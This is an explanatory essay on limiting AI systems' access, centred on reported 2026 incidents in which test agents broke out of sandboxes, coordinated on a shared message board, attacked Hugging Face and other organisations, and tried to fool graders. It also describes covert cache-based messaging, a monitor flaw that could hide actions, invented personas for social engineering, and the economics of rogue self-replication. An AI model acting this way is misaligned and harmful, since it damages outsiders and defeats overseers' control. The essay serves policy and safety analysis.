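The phishing argument is somewhat weaker for agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the website and collects the passwords has far more evidence of what is going on than a chatbot that only writes the email. But an attacker can still hide the context by dividing up the work, as GTG-1002's operators did.

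Supporters of rules for models accept much of this. Anderljung and colleagues write that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. They see this as a reason to regulate models, because a developer can't predict who will end up with one, and rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or power stations, will miss some of the worst dangers. Criminals and hostile governments won't follow those rules, and some abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, would be dangerous in almost any setting open to the public.

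Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary biology, so the only way to ensure that a model doesn't help is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer can block dangerous help without blocking too much legitimate work. A developer clearly can't do this for emails, but has a better chance with detailed instructions for a weapon, because few people have a good reason to ask for them.

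O'Keefe (2024) argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes care in each case. Both kinds of protection are worthwhile for the dosing error, because the developer can make it rarer for everyone and the hospital can keep its pharmacists checking for it.

Lawmakers still have to decide which companies should have which duties. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers companies that modify someone else's model. The law could require them to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities, or it could require the original developer to build in safeguards and limit what others may change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than particular models or uses. It argues that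 such rules would do the most to help governments and the public understand the risks.

Regulating only downstream companies could make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a company that makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it. Each decides how much to invest in performance and safety. Researchers who used a model of this kind explain in Fast Company Middle East that a weak rule for the specialist can lead the larger company to do less because it can rely on the specialist to meet the minimum. In some cases they modelled, well-chosen requirements for both companies made the product safer and left both better off financially. These results are theoretical and depend on regulators setting the requirements at the right level.

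## What happens when a model gets access it was not meant to have?

Protections around a model depend on someone knowing what the model can reach. In July 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked outsiders over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents offline. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, but expected them to use it to download tools.

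| Tester | Access intended | Access that existed | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolated computers, with software from an internal store | A shared store that let agents exchange messages and had flaws that opened a way to the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face, with loss of private data and code |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Simulated networks with no internet | An open internet connection | Break-ins at three organisations |
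| AISI | Open internet, for downloading tools | The same | None found |

All three were testing hacking skills and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would do the same.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, and a research model it never meant to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, and to install any software it needed from an internal store.

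But the agents all used the same store, where they could leave text for others to read. On 8 July, one agent used it to ask for help with its task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Agents also exploited unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

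About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from having access to one server to having high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also misused a customer's account at another company and broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing provider. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

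Some of the unintended access was already known. Agents had passed notes through the store in May, and some had reached the internet by the end of the month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found, removed a shared password and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents found a new way to exchange messages.

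### Why so many agents joined in

The agents needed considerable skill to find unreported flaws. The research model carried out most of the activity, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. But skill alone doesn't explain the attack, because the agents could instead have reported that their tasks were impossible.

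Many of the tasks probably were. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If each task is counted once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but attacked it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board, more than 90% joined the attack. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen login details.

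These figures show a strong tendency among agents on the board, but at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents the company had launched used it. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined the attack if they had found the board. The board exposed agents to requests from other agents, and some agents had learned in training that cooperation was beneficial.

Training had also rewarded more harmful habits. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to copy the original and received full credit. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the research model and found that such probing became more common as training went on. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. Unintended access during training can therefore give a model a tendency that persists after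 the original gap is closed.

Some agents had far larger token budgets, and so more computing power, than the company's products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the board. Their longer runs alone could explain this, because they had more chances to come across the board.

The size of an agent's budget also affected its role. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help the others.

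The harness and instructions also affected the model's behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran a model with the harness and instructions of Codex, its coding product, and found that the rate of attacks on systems outside the model's task could fall to less than a hundredth of its level in the test setup. The company was testing its own product, but if the result holds, the high rate in July depended on the test setup and would be a poor estimate for the same model elsewhere.

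Nobody can assign each factor a definite share of the blame, for the same reason that nobody can uniquely divide the joint effect of a better model and more computing power. Without the gaps in the sandbox, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face by this route. Less capable agents might not have found the gaps, and agents more inclined to stop would not have used them. Smaller budgets would probably have reduced the number of attackers, but a few agents could still have done serious damage.

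### What were the agents trying to achieve?

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported a similar explanation in July, along with a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

According to METR, agents on the board worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags for full marks.

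The investigators had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive. About 60 were mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The categories overlap, and nobody checked the sorting in detail, so the split is rough. METR's explanation still fits the events better, because the agents already had the flags when they attacked. Keeping solutions off the internet probably would not have prevented the attack, but telling the agents exactly how the test was graded might have.

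METR investigated with Redwood Research for six days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators could not run the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives, because the investigators could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote them.

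### An open connection in a supposedly closed test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Irregular had supplied the simulated networks. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

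| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took login details from a company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to enter a security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was a simulation |
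| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Access mattered more here than unusual capability, since Claude used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. Computing power probably mattered little, because an ordinary script can scan 9,000 targets.

Propensity is harder to judge. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developer intends. This is reasonable for the research model, which had false information about its surroundings and stopped when it found out. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept attacking in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

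Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then treated unfamiliar security certificates and the date, 2026, as proof of a simulation. A model's caution is of little use if the model can easily convince itself that its actions will harm nobody.

The newest of the three models behaved best, but each model faced a different task, so the incidents are not a fair comparison. The overall rate of one run in 23,500 is also weak evidence of how cautious Claude is, because many of the other runs may not have had an open connection.

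### Internet access by design

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which agents had only the access the testers intended. Seven models made 122 attempts at two simulated networks. The agents could use the open internet but not AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out of the sandbox. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 actions on the internet that went beyond the task.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The model also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

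In Stix and colleagues' terms, the agents had an affordance, internet access, without clear limits on their permission to use it. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering, which means deceiving people into helping an attack. It had thought that models trained to behave well did not need such instructions.

A faulty prompt in some runs also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had all the information they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

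AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it had no system for monitoring these tests as they ran, and in several cases only an alert person prevented harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed further cases on the same day, 4 August.

### The same access with different models

In AISI's tests, which gave both models the same internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But most of the 19 actions beyond the task came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents built on what it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and the models' tendency to go beyond the task may differ less than these percentages do.

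In September, AISI compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation, where an attack could not reach real people. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks like these reach victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off.

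If both models behaved this way in 1,000 similar tasks, Astra would complete about 292 unrequested attacks and Sol about 63. An operator who judged a level of access acceptable for Sol could not assume the same for Astra. AISI made a similar mistake before its July incident. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

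The percentages depend on both how often a model tries to attack and how often it succeeds. If both models tried in 30% of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded in one attempt out of five, the results would be close to those AISI observed, even though the models had the same propensity to attack. Astra may well have been better at completing attacks, since it solved AISI's Zero Energy network and Sol never did. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help to separate capability from propensity.

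### Could a model obtain computing power for itself?

OpenAI's agents have already gained access they were not meant to have, in a limited sense. They controlled servers at Hugging Face and a customer's computing environment at Modal. On 19 July, agents running another internal model also gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster. The agents used machines like these to run commands, move files and reach other systems.

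The agents had taken over computers, but the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol were still running on OpenAI's hardware. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. None of the computers the agents had taken over kept the coordinators running. Activity fell sharply, even though Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day.

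To keep running without its developer, a model would need a copy of its weights on hardware it controlled. AISI has tested whether models can carry out the steps involved, and according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, their success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests took place in controlled settings, and AISI saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

A model's success rates on separate steps can overstate its chance of completing the whole process. If replication took five independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. But if it could try 20 times and failed attempts had no consequences, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 80%. More computing power at the start would allow more attempts, which would help the model obtain more computing power.

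In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined a larger danger, that copies of a model running on their own could earn money, buy chips and multiply. It found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale. Models were much weaker then, and METR was reasoning about future ones rather than reporting an experiment. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about the obstacles, though none of the agents was trying to set up a lasting copy of itself.

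### What keeps such cases small

A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 200 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. An intruder could divide the model among many hijacked computers, but it would run very slowly over ordinary internet connections. A smaller model would fit on more machines but would probably be worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

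Renting suitable hardware takes money. Suppose a machine that can run one copy costs $20 an hour, or $14,400 for a 30-day month. Let r be what a copy earns in a month, c what it costs, and d the share of copies that someone shuts down each month. If the copies spend all their earnings on more machines, their number changes each month by the factor:

G = (1 − d) × r/c

If each copy earns $20,000 a month and nobody shuts any down, the monthly growth factor G is 1.39, and one copy becomes about 50 in a year. If people shut down 30% of the copies each month, G falls to 0.97 and the number of copies slowly shrinks. A moderate rate of detection could therefore stop the growth even if every copy were profitable. A copy that earns only $10,000 a month can't cover its rent.

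The earnings are the most uncertain part of this calculation. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account, and all of them failed. This was a single run in which money was only a side issue, but it suggests that a model can be good at hacking and still struggle to pay for something cheap.

Identity checks are a weaker obstacle. Mythos 5 eventually found an email provider that did not require a phone number. OpenAI's agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, and the company has not observed any successes. But the agents got in anyway with real users' login details, which identity checks on new customers do little to prevent.

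How long an agent can go unnoticed varies widely. AISI found and stopped its agents within three days of the first unsanctioned action. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents two days after they reached its production systems, but OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and the two affected organisations it was able to contact had not detected them either. A copy of a model on rented hardware would have to stay hidden for as long as it ran, but it might look to the cloud provider like any other customer running a large model day and night.

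## How can access to tools and computing power be limited?

The developer of a model decides who may use it and how many tokens they get. The organisation that deploys the model decides which tools and passwords to give it, and a cloud provider decides who can rent its chips. Each can therefore limit a different source of risk.

| Who acts | Measure | What it limits | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
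| Developer | Staged release | The people who use the model | At least one case in which an early stage exposed faults |
| Developer | Token budgets and rate limits | Computing power | Tests of models, but not of real attackers |
| Developer | Offline training and testing | Internet access | Attempted break-outs by the developer's own agents |
| Deploying organisation | Least privilege | Tools and credentials | Follows from the design, if the barrier holds |
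| Deploying organisation | Separating reading from acting | Dangerous combinations of tools | Mostly argument |
| Deploying organisation | Human approval | Mistaken or harmful actions | Experiments, with poor results |
| Deploying organisation | Spending limits | The size of a financial loss | Follows from the design, if the barrier holds |
| Cloud provider | Customer checks and monitoring | Access to chips | Argument |

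Evidence from real use is scarce, partly because a company rarely learns which attacks a limit prevented.

### What the developer can limit

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few testers first, then to selected customers and finally to the public, and can stop at any stage if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. As the model gains access to more systems, the company depends more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

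OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during employee use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused employees' access, built new tests from the failures, then restored limited access. Rare failures are harder to catch through staged access. If a medicine assistant makes one dangerous error per ten million user-weeks, a first stage with a million users has only a 33% chance of revealing one within four weeks.

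A developer can also restrict individual functions. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI planned in December 2025 to let only known groups use its latest models for security work. In September 2026, the company limited the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of selected testers. The model can still perform these functions, so the protection depends on the company choosing trustworthy users and on nobody stealing their accounts.

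Limits on computing power can apply per attempt, per minute or to an account's total use. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, no model completed the simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent limited to 100,000 tokens a minute could use 30 million in five hours. A limit of 10 million tokens per attempt would interrupt the attack, but the user could have the agent save its notes and start again. Limiting the whole account to 20 million tokens a month would stop the attack, but it would also cut off a programmer who uses a million tokens on each of 22 working days. Attackers can also open several accounts. AISI's tests are good evidence that models achieve less with fewer tokens, but they don't show how many criminals a limit would stop.

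### What the deploying organisation can limit

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. This can be hard to achieve when an agent runs commands on the user's own computer, as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the standard settings for a project let those commands change most files in the project folder and read most files elsewhere, but block network access.

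Each setting is a compromise between security and usefulness. Programming tools need files from all over the computer, so a stricter limit on reading would break ordinary work, but a looser one may let the agent read stored passwords. Blocking the network prevents a command from uploading those passwords, but also from downloading software the project needs. Even within these limits, the agent could hide malicious code in a program that tidies the user's files, and the editor might run that code outside the sandbox when the user next saves a file. Least privilege reliably prevents forbidden actions as long as the barrier has no flaws, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the access it still has.

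An organisation can also assign reading and acting to different agents. For example, one agent reads incoming invoices and fills in a form with the supplier, the invoice number and the amount. A second agent makes payments but sees only the form, and ordinary software checks that the supplier is on an approved list and the amount is a number. A hostile invoice could still cause a wrong payment. But if the form has no free-text field that could carry an instruction, the invoice couldn't make the second agent send out the customer database, which breaks up Willison's trifecta.

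Human approval is best reserved for irreversible steps, because frequent requests cause their own problems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustration from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have required a user's approval. At ten seconds each, these approvals would take two hours. They report that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules, so asking for more approvals can leave an agent with fewer restrictions. An employer can prevent this by controlling permissions centrally.

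Asking people for approval less often saves their attention, but may not make them reliable. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers rejected only about 17% of them, even early in a session.

A spending limit caps losses even if no one recognises an attack. It should apply to all agents combined, since 40 agents with separate limits of $500 a week can lose $20,000 a week between them. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an agent may ignore a written instruction.

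### What a cloud provider can check

Before renting out a large number of chips, a cloud provider can ask who the customer is, who is paying and what the chips are for. It can then watch for sudden growth, unusual network traffic or payments from stolen cards. Because these checks control access to computing power, they can work even when the customer has stolen or downloaded an AI model.

False alarms are a serious problem for monitoring. Suppose ten of a provider's 100,000 customers are running attacks, and its monitoring flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. About 1,009 customers would be flagged, only nine of them attackers. The provider could investigate all of them but could hardly cut them all off. An attacker can also rent a few chips from each of several providers, so that no provider sees anything unusual.

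Even imperfect checks could keep copies of a model from multiplying on rented hardware, as the earlier growth calculation illustrates. But a company that only rents out chips may see little of what its customers do. Anthropic could read GTG-1002's requests because it hosted the model the group used.

### Auditing a change before making it

Sharkey and colleagues propose that auditors examine any planned change to a system's affordances before it takes effect. Such changes include a wider release, new tools or interfaces, a new harness, weaker guardrails, and training on live interactions. The audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests of the model, and would be more thorough for more capable systems and broader access. A wider release would proceed in stages, with another audit before each stage. Some guardrails would require the system to ask a person before using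 the internet, spending money, running code or starting new copies of itself.

The proposal goes further than the Code's re-testing triggers, which each company chooses. Sharkey and colleagues put safety ahead of cost, political feasibility and current technical barriers, but they believe all their proposals could and should be carried out.

The first assumption is that someone plans the change. Nobody proposed giving OpenAI's agents a message board or connecting Anthropic's tests to the internet. An auditor who read the plans for those tests would have concluded that the models had no internet access. Auditors could catch such errors only by testing what the models could actually reach, and they would have to repeat the test because a later change to the network could open a new route.

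The number of changes also makes auditing difficult. A company with 200 agents that gives each one a new tool every month would need about ten audits per working day. Matching the effort to the risk helps, since a calculator hardly needs an audit. But small changes can combine into something dangerous, such as when an agent that already reads private email gains a tool that loads images from the web.

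Auditors also need enough access to find problems the company missed. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says this access is very narrow. Von Arx adds that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

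The agreements show that a developer can let outsiders see sensitive material. They don't test the proposal itself, because the assessors study topics such as alignment and monitoring, and ITPro doesn't mention them having the power to approve new access before OpenAI grants it. Apollo Research, where Sharkey and colleagues worked, also stands to benefit from demand for audits.

OpenAI has moved partway towards the idea for its own training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument for safety of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls this an aspiration. A developer that writes its own safety case may also repeat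 its own mistakes in it.

### Starting with what the operator controls

The proposal by Stix and colleagues requires no new institution. An operator can apply it today, one system at a time, by going through the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. For a hospital that wants an agent to reschedule appointments, the steps would look roughly like this:

1. **Context:** The hospital decides whether the use is high-stakes and traces which other systems depend on the calendar. If the calendar also controls staffing, a mistake could leave a ward without nurses.
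2. **Affordances:** It asks whether the agent needs each kind of access, and lists everything that access would allow. The agent needs the calendar but perhaps not patients' records, and access to the calendar might let it delete appointments as well as move them.
3. **Permissions:** It allows the agent to move single appointments, forbids deletion, and weighs the time saved by less supervision against the harm a mistake could do.

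A hospital should consider that a more advanced AI system might persuade a poorly informed employee to give it more access. This risk is smaller if employees can't grant new permissions alone.

These steps are useful because the hospital can take them without measuring the agent's capabilities or propensities. But the hospital must be able to list what each affordance allows, which is feasible for a calendar but practically impossible for a command line. The barriers must also hold regardless of the model's abilities. OpenAI's software store failed as a barrier in July because the agents were skilled enough to find a way through it. An operator therefore needs some estimate of capability, at least to judge how strong the barriers must be.

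Stix and colleagues, whose case rests on argument rather than measurement, don't expect such limits to hold indefinitely. They predict growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in more important settings and give it broader access. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" unless it manages this pressure well. In that state, AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They also recommend emergency plans, testing before deployment, and monitoring by both people and AI.

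### What the laboratories did in 2026

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own models more than any rule required. Most of the pauses were short, but the limits on internet access have lasted longer.

| Company | Restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped research runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, after the July attack | Restored case by case, with many Astra runs still waiting in mid-August |
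| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Paused training and tool use of its most capable models on 20 September | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Removed live internet access from frontier training | Still in force in November |
| Anthropic | Suspended higher-risk training environments and some hacking tests | No clear public statement that all have resumed |
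| Anthropic | Delayed the first training phase of a new model to protect its weights from theft | Lasted more than a month |
| Anthropic | Removed live internet access from internal agent tests | In force since October, with no end date |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company separated risky work from the internet, removed shared services that agents might exploit, and designed its networks so that one break-in would not be enough for an agent to get out. The company also extended its monitoring to more research runs.

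This did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training used an error in the settings of the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused both training and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

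During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one), and discovered hidden ways to communicate. One of these used a processor's cache, its fast short-term memory, which few people would have listed as an affordance. One agent changed data in the cache, and another read the message by timing how long the data took to load.

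OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing" their activity from its monitors. This claim is modest, since some of the agents did reach the internet, and it suggests that OpenAI's safety now depends on monitoring as well as barriers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

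Monitoring helps only if someone can stop the agents in time. Under OpenAI's August targets, an alert should go out within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, or they must pause the work. In November, OpenAI reported that a newer control can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of the order. The whole response would take about an hour, well below the nearly 13 hours in which agents spread through Hugging Face's systems. But a later model that spread 20 times as fast would need only 39 minutes, which is less time than the response would take.

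Anthropic's pause is harder to assess. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the halt to reinforcement learning as temporary. According to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*, the company later confirmed in its filing for a stock market listing that it had suspended higher-risk training environments.

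UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic's reviews also found agents that had exploited flaws in websites, including US government sites, while searching for information. Agents had also used link-shortening services to get information past restrictions, and one sent a false murder report to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic thinks flawed training environments may have led its models to expect a reward for finding loopholes. It has built tools that blocked similar behaviour in tests, but tests on known tricks don't show how well the tools would handle new ones.

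### What the limits cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers. On a fixed number of chips, this would leave about 17% less computing power for that inference. The company also reports great cost and delay to its research. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). These pressures give a company a reason to end a pause early, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it has.

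Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most tests. To keep its models useful without it, the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can practise searching and using applications. OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not explained what would meet that standard.

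Some tests are less realistic offline because a real attacker can look for tools on the internet, as OpenAI notes about AISI's July tests. Removing internet access protects outsiders but may cause testers to underestimate what the model can do. A large offline collection of tools could make these tests more realistic, though it would not include tools published after it was put together.

Complete physical separation would be even more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, says researchers would have to work at data centres around the world, and he doubts the extra security would justify this. Network barriers are less burdensome, but they depend on correct configuration, which was lacking in Anthropic's tests with Irregular and again at OpenAI in September.

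### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer enforce its limits on people who run their own copies. An organisation that runs a downloaded model can still protect itself with least privilege and spending limits, but an attacker has no reason to adopt them. A cloud provider may notice an attacker who rents chips, but if the attacker uses privately owned hardware, the victim must rely mostly on its own defences.

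The decision to publish a model is the developer's last chance to limit access. Sharkey and colleagues would allow publication only if an audit shows that the risks are small enough. Tests of behaviour can't prove that a model lacks an ability, so meeting that standard for the most capable models may require a much better understanding of how they work internally.
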